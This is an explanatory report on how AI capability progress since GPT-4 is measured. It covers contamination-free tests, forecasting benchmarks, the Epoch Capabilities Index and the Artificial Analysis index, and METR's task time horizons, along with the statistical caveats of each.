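When testers cannot run every model straight after an exam, they can look for a jump in scores among models released later. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for AIME 2025, using 90 models. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems that came out before any of the models. Their equation uses the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

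log-odds of AIME score = α + β × (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the exam, 0 if before).

If the later models had memorised AIME answers, they would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ would be positive. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If the true value of γ were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. The study found no clear evidence of inflated scores, but could not rule out a modest effect.

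This evidence is indirect. Developers may have improved later models at hard competition problems in particular, which would make γ positive without any leak. If the later models had memorised more of MATH-500, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which could hide a leak. The result also does not contradict MathArena's finding of inflated scores on AIME 2024, since that exam had been online for a year longer.

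### Forecasts of future events

No training data can contain the outcome of an event that has not happened. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test based on this, and the Forecasting Research Institute still runs it. Every two weeks, models give probabilities for 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of the questions from databases (for example, whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030). Testers would get results sooner by asking about past events, but *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that such tests are error-prone and often leak information about the outcome.

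The test uses the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty so that it can compare models that answered different questions.

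Forecasting is one of the few clean tests with a result for GPT-4 itself. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, scored 0.081. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4 eliminated 48% of the error, GPT-4.5 60% and the superforecasters 68%.

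Some of GPT-4.5's lead came from copying market forecasts. The prompts for market questions included the market's forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. The database questions had no market forecast to copy, and the best scores on those still improved by about 0.020 a year. Newer models may also benefit from more recent knowledge, because the models had no access to news in this test and GPT-4 had to rely on older information.

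Teams can also enter systems that combine several models with search tools. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These results depend on the harness as well as the model. In an earlier round, Cassi added a step that let a model revise any forecast that differed greatly from the market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that this step improved the score by nearly 0.01, about a third of the difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

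In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market prices they were given, which the superforecasters also saw. On market questions, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Copying the price would score 70.9%. The institute's own test runs typically scored 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, so nearly all of their apparent skill on market questions came from the market.

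Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters compete against AI bots in each tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of bots against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

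| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The first four tournaments show no improvement, but the estimates are very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −21.8 to −0.7). By 2026 the gap between the bots and the professionals had almost disappeared, and the difference in the summer could easily have been due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. The strongest forecasting systems are usually specialised, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

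### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved research problem has no published solution that could have been in a model's training data. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

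Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The 372 results therefore mean that the model made at least some progress on about 9% of them. Without the number of problems attempted, readers couldn't tell how often the model succeeds, since 372 results would be 93% of 400 problems but less than 0.1% of 400,000. A developer can also get a longer list of results from an unchanged model by giving it more problems.

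The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, because some problems remain open after generations of effort and others only because few people have tried them. The figure of 372 combines complete solutions with partial progress, so the rate of full solutions may be lower.

To measure improvement since 2023, researchers would need GPT-4's success rate on the same 4,000 problems, and no such trial exists. They could still run one if they had access to the original model, because its training ended years before the solutions appeared. They would need the full list of problems, including those the new model failed to solve, and would have to decide how much inference compute to allow GPT-4, which was not trained to reason at length. GPT-4 would probably solve very few, since even the later GPT-4o scored below 10% on a competition for school pupils. Without this trial, the size of the improvement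 remains unmeasured, but there is little reason to doubt that models have improved.

An unsolved problem can be a clean test only until someone publishes a solution, which may then enter later models' training data. Testers can avoid this by giving several models the same unsolved problems at the same time.

Questions drawn from very recent papers are a compromise, because their answers are known but have had little time to spread. *Beyond Benchmarks* takes such questions from the abstracts of new mathematics papers each month. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of 103 questions from early 2026, and GPT-5.4 answered 67%. GPT-5.5 did much worse when it had to write formal proofs in Lean, proving seven of 41 statements from recent papers (17%). These scores are not comparable with the 45% for OpenAI's October manuscripts, which covers only work in which the model had already made progress.

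### Practice and the choice of subject

A new question may still be of a familiar type. Developers can train a model on thousands of old olympiad problems, and the answers are easy to check automatically, which makes the problems well suited to reinforcement learning. This practice does make the model better at olympiads, but its score may overstate how much it has improved at other mathematics. Researchers can estimate the effect of practice by giving older models the same practice before comparing them with newer ones.

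MathArena's results also show that a model's ability can be uneven within mathematics. Kangaroo, a contest for middle-school pupils, includes problems that depend on pictures, and people find it much easier than AIME or HMMT. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on Kangaroo (72.3%) than on the written competitions with numerical answers (78.3%). The imbalance is smaller in GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, which scored 94.9% on Kangaroo and 92.3% on the written competitions.

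Many clean tests use mathematics and programming because both regularly supply new questions with answers that software can check. Much other work lacks such answers. Forecasting tests cover other subjects, but their standard questions are short and have definite yes-or-no answers. Alexander considers it an open question how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash. Even within mathematics, the tests in *Beyond Benchmarks* leave out explaining ideas, forming conjectures and working through a problem with another person.

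## Combining many benchmarks into one index

No single benchmark gives informative scores for both the best models of 2023 and those of 2026, so none can be used alone to compare them. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of the school math problems in GSM8K, which left later models little room to improve. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME exam, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%. GPT-5 scored only 27% on FrontierMath, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the leading models of mid-2024 all scored 0% or 1%, too close together to rank them.

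Each test covers part of the range of difficulty, and the parts overlap. An index can use the overlaps to place all the models on one scale, even those that were never given the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a statistical model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index simply averages scores on a chosen set of tests.

### How the ECI joins overlapping tests

The ECI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of scores. The ECI applies the same idea to models, but treats each whole benchmark as if it were one question. Its formula is

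score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right.
- C_m is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

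A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose benchmark A has a slope of 1 and one model scores 88% on it. The curve reaches 88% at 2 units above its midpoint, so this model's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A weaker model scores 27%, which puts it 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the two models differ by 3 units.

Suppose the stronger model also takes a harder benchmark, B, with the same slope, and scores 50%. B's difficulty must equal that model's capability, so B is 2 units harder than A. A third model has taken only B and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above B and 3 units above A. It is therefore 4 units more capable than the weakest model, even though the two models have no test in common.

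Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models across a wider range.

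The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer has to estimate them together. It starts with guesses, uses them to predict every score, and adjusts them until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty goes up, and a good score on it counts for more. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of this procedure, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve give little information about a model's capability.

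Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless.

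### What *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the study. The study used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method had to estimate 253 unknown quantities from these scores. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used the same setup for every model, and others came from outside sources with varying harnesses.

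One number per model predicted the scores fairly well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, and among those with more than 25 it explained 71%. One would expect this if models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others.

The capability of the best available model rose almost in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The paper sets its zero and unit by a different benchmark than the ECI does, so its numbers are much smaller than ECI scores. The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the straight line isn't an assumption built into it. However, Ho and colleagues also found signs of a faster rise from 2024. The ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is less than five months of progress at the average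 rate.

Ho and colleagues then added older models to compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second step (0.99) is about 1.6 times as large as the first (0.61). They describe it as possibly twice as large, and warn that the early estimates rest on sparse data.

That warning matters when comparing the step from InstructGPT to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In Epoch AI's December 2025 version of the ECI, which it also extended to older models, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) scored 104.6, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. The first step is 21.2 points and the second is 24.2, only 14% larger. But the 90% interval for InstructGPT's score runs from 80.0 to 111.7, so even if the other two scores are exactly right, the second step could be anywhere from about half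 to 1.7 times the size of the first.

Both comparisons also start from an instruction-tuned GPT-3, not the original 2020 model. The original was probably weaker, so starting from it would make the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 larger. The data are evidence against the idea that GPT-5 was a minor improvement on GPT-4, since in both versions of the scale the step between them is at least as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They do not show that progress doubled from one generation to the next.

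### Current scores

The ECI combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores below come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Set by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
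| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Set by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The formula can turn these numbers back into test scores. With the difficulty and slope given above for ARC-AGI, a model at GPT-4's level should score about 2% and one at Claude Fable 5's level about 97%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same two models should score about 18% and 80%. These are predictions from the overall score, and a model can do better or worse on a particular test.

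The intervals for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4 are almost 30 points apart. Fable 5 scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so the two models were statistically tied. ProPakistani called the one-point lead "significant" because it returned Anthropic to the top of the ranking.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and their weights. The tests include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and its own AA-Omniscience. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9, nearly 5 points more than the best model from any other company (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

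An average is easy to understand and check, but the weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 60% on science, and another scores 70% and 76%. With equal weights, the first model leads 75 to 73. If science counts for 60% of the total, the second leads 73.6 to 72. The right weighting depends on what the reader wants a model for.

Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index as old ones become too easy. Suppose a model scores 95% on an easy test and 45% on a hard one, for an average of 70%. If a new test on which the model scores 25% replaces the easy one, the average drops to 35%, although the model has not changed. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, testers would have to run both on the same version.

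The ECI handles new tests better because it estimates their difficulty. A hard new benchmark gets a high difficulty estimate, so a low score on it does not count as a decline. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds data, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested the model again. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in the December 2025 data to 153.1 in the September 2026 data, while GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. A fair comparison therefore uses scores from the same edition.

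Readers also need to know whose version of the index they are reading. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak and Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

Both indexes depend on choices about what to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their scale, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They also acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

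An index score can include answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that this happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 for the index. The score of 64.9 therefore describes the product customers use, which differs slightly from the underlying model.

### Does the curve create the equal steps?

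Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, though there are good reasons to doubt this. In theory, according to the *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. If so, the ECI would be an interval scale, unlike ordinary benchmark scores, and could show whether progress is slowing down.

The size of the steps depends on the curve Epoch AI assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats the rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as equal steps of one unit each, though the scores themselves do not require this. A straight line as steep as the curve at 50% would make the same rises worth 0.92, 0.60 and 0.29 units. A model that improved by one unit a year on the curve would appear to slow sharply on the line.

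Ho and colleagues tried such a line on their own data, making it flat at 0% and at 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation, slightly more than the curve's 86.4%, and the two were about equally good at predicting scores left out of the calculation. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the curve that produces the ECI's steps.

The choice between these two shapes probably matters less for the index than for a single benchmark, because the curve is almost straight near 50% and most models in the index score in the middle range on at least one test. The difference is greatest for models with only very high or very low scores, and Epoch AI now excludes those models.

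A harder problem is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, one could stretch any part of the capability scale, say between 140 and 150, and redraw each benchmark's curve to compensate. The predicted scores and the order of the models would stay the same, but the distances between the models would change. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which version of the scale is right.

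Some benchmarks do not fit the logistic curve that the ECI assumes. Even a perfect model would score only about 95% on MMLU because some of its questions are faulty, but the ECI's curve keeps rising towards 100%. On a benchmark made up of very easy and very hard questions, scores would level off after models had solved the easy ones, and a logistic curve has no such plateau in the middle.

An ECI point also doesn't correspond to a fixed improvement in test results. With the slopes given earlier, 10 more points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If every benchmark had the same slope, each point would multiply the odds of answering a benchmark question correctly by the same amount, and the scale would have equal steps in that sense. Even then, doubling those odds might not make a model equally more useful at every level, and Epoch AI acknowledges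 that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

### Does the choice of benchmarks distort the scale?

People design benchmarks for the models available at the time, and Epoch AI looks for tests that are widely used and not yet saturated. This selection need not bias the index, because the formula allows for differences in difficulty. In principle, the formula can also detect whether newer tests cover a narrower range of ability, because those tests will have steeper slopes. But this relies on the assumed curve and requires that enough models have taken both old and new tests.

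Some of the links between benchmarks are weak. In Epoch AI's published data, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores are near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other, where a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. They therefore show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but only roughly how much harder. Other benchmarks in the index help link the two.

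Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depend on particular benchmarks by recalculating the scale 100 times, each time leaving out some at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of tests is responsible for the rise. But this check cannot detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because a random selection from a set weighted towards mathematics will usually be weighted the same way.

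They also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading company had reported its results with ten on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, it is small compared with the gain of about one unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Companies could still have tuned their models to the broader type of task that both groups contain, which this comparison would not detect.

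### Do new reasoning tests favour reasoning models?

The most specific worry is that the index's measure of "general capability" may have shifted toward reasoning ability. In 2024, reasoning models appeared and testers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks at which these models are strongest. If the growing share of such benchmarks changed what the index measures, the new models would have gained points partly because of that change.

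The timing fits this account. Benchmarks released since 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. A steep slope does not inflate the index by itself, because a given rise in score on a steep benchmark adds fewer points. But the index would be inflated if the calculation underestimated the slopes of the new tests, which is possible because the method in the original paper penalises large estimates.

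In April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether the pace of improvement had changed on four measures of capability, and found a change on three. A single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth, an index based on the second version of WeirdML. If reasoning models had improved equally at everything, this index should have shown the same change as the others.

WeirdML may be an exception for other reasons. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The lack of evidence for a faster rise on WeirdML is therefore not strong evidence that the faster rise on the other tests came from the choice of tests.

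A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models identify places from images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that, after general capability, the largest difference between models was a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which it named "Claudiness". Adding coding tests to the index would therefore raise Claude models' scores relative to Gemini models' scores, even if neither had changed.

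So the choice of tests probably had some effect on the distances between models, but nobody has measured how large it was around 2024. Testers could measure it by running models from before and after the change on a balanced set of tasks, including many that do not require long reasoning, and seeing whether the gap between them shrinks.

### What the ranking supports

The order of the models depends much less on these assumptions. Stretching the scale changes the distances between models but not their order, so it cannot put GPT-4 above GPT-5. A different mix of benchmarks could reverse the order of two models with different strengths, but GPT-5 and its successors beat GPT-4 on old exams, new exams, programming tasks and puzzles, so almost any reasonable mix would rank them higher.

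When Epoch AI recalculated the index in December 2025 with older models included, the largest change in rank was from 97th to 102nd place. Models with similar scores can still swap places. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in that edition and behind it in September 2026, and their intervals overlapped both times.

The order also supports some comparisons of distance. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 on any version of the scale, because o3 lies between the other two. But the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 cover separate parts of the scale, so the order doesn't show which is larger, because stretching one part could reverse the result. Nor does it show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, since that always requires comparing separate parts of the scale.

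A ranking can still help with part of the dispute over diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that GPT-4 had held first place on the ECI for longer than any other model. In the September 2026 scores, GPT-4 led for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus appeared at the end of February 2024. No later leader had held first place for more than about three and a half months. The length of a lead depends partly on when companies choose to release their models, so it does not directly measure the pace of research.

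The scores support Marcus's point in April 2024 that no model was clearly ahead of GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus was then 0.3 points above GPT-4 and the latest GPT-4 Turbo was 1.4 points above it, gaps far smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score. Five months later, OpenAI released o1-mini, whose uncertainty interval of 133.0 to 138.0 is entirely above GPT-4's.

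## How long a task models can complete

METR, an evaluation group, measures task length in human working time because it is easier to picture than ECI points, which have meaning only within their index. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons by release date is influential in public debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the underlying test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

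A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets:

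- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the test-taker writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from examples.
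- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.

METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

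For most tasks, Kwa and colleagues measured length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete the task successfully. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. They had no successful timed attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. They set the length of RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, and a model passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

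Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts. To turn the results into a horizon, the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is a slope, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that the ECI also uses. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The approach resembles item response theory, except that it bases a task's difficulty on how long people needed rather than on how often models failed.

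The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the formula is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a slope close to 1. When the slope is 1, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about two thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

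A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon on the original tasks, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model twice on a task would therefore help much less than if every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success.

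Two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because that improvement can make the curve shallower.

### The doubling time in three versions

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days.

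Records of failed attempts show that the kinds of failure also changed. In 12 of 31 failures, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. It gave up early more often than GPT-4 (16 times against 8), though that may be because the tasks it still failed were harder.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with a new harness and 228 tasks. Of these, 31 were eight hours or longer, up from 14. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported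 that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

| Version | Tasks | Longest 50% horizon reported | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 59 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 212 days, for models since 2019 |
| January 2026 (1.1) | 228 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 131 days, for models since 2023 |
| November 2026 | New, longer tasks | 27 hours | About 110 days |

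It would be a mistake to read the last column as a record of progress speeding up, because both the tasks and the period changed between versions. For models since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones 131, as METR reported in January. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. (The figure had come down from 212 days as METR added the models of 2025.)

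Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew from 25-fold, the figure in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison of generations, to 61-fold, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and attributes only a small part of the shift to the new harness.

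### From 3.5 minutes to 27 hours

Twenty-seven hours is about 460 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. That is nearly nine doublings in the 44 months from March 2023 to November 2026, or one every five months.

This calculation takes its starting figure from one test and its final figure from another, and the two tests don't seem fully comparable. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from there, the best models would have reached about 70 hours by late November, not 27. The February figure may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than old tasks of the same length.

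The February figure is uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Version 1.1 had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. That left few tasks that the model always failed, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate fell to 50%. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set of tasks.

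Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to interpret the scale at this point. In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27-hour horizon in November is closer to her first forecast, though the tasks were different.

A comparison within version 1.1 is safer. GPT-4 scores 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores 320 minutes, a 91-fold increase, or about six and a half doublings. The intervals are wide here too, at 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval is still about 25 times the top of GPT-4's.

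That 25-fold figure is probably too pessimistic, because the two horizons tend to be wrong in the same direction. If METR chose tasks that are unusually hard for their length, every model's measured horizon would be too short, but the ratio between two horizons would change less. Kwa and colleagues therefore had more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

### Models that testers can no longer run

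Giving the new tasks to the old models would avoid the need to join two tests, but METR did this for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some models because they had been well behind the best of their day, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed large changes to the harness. Others were no longer publicly available.

GPT-4 is among the 14 only because METR had run it on the new tasks, in the old harness, before OpenAI withdrew the version it tested. Outside testers can't run a withdrawn model on tasks they write later. They can compare 2023 models like this with newer ones on a harder test only indirectly, through models that were run on both that test and an older one, as the ECI does with its benchmarks. Models with published weights don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy, but the weights of GPT-4, the starting point for most claims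 about progress since 2023, have not been published.

The harness used for GPT-4 probably matters little to the overall comparison. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old harness to 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are about half a doubling, enough to reverse the order of two similar models but small compared with the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. On the version 1.1 tasks, METR tried three models in both harnesses, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both.

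METR now picks a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so some of the growth in task length may come from better harnesses.

### How reliable are the hours?

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates. METR (2026) compared such estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three.

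Errors of this kind make the longest listed times too long on average, because the tasks at the top of the list include some that METR overestimated, while the long tasks it underestimated are further down. The horizons of models good enough to complete the longest tasks on the list are therefore too long as well. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, or half a doubling, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

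The shape of the curve can also distort the estimates. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible for a model with a horizon of many hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The failures had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. METR tried about ten other reasonable ways of fitting the data, and for recent models these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

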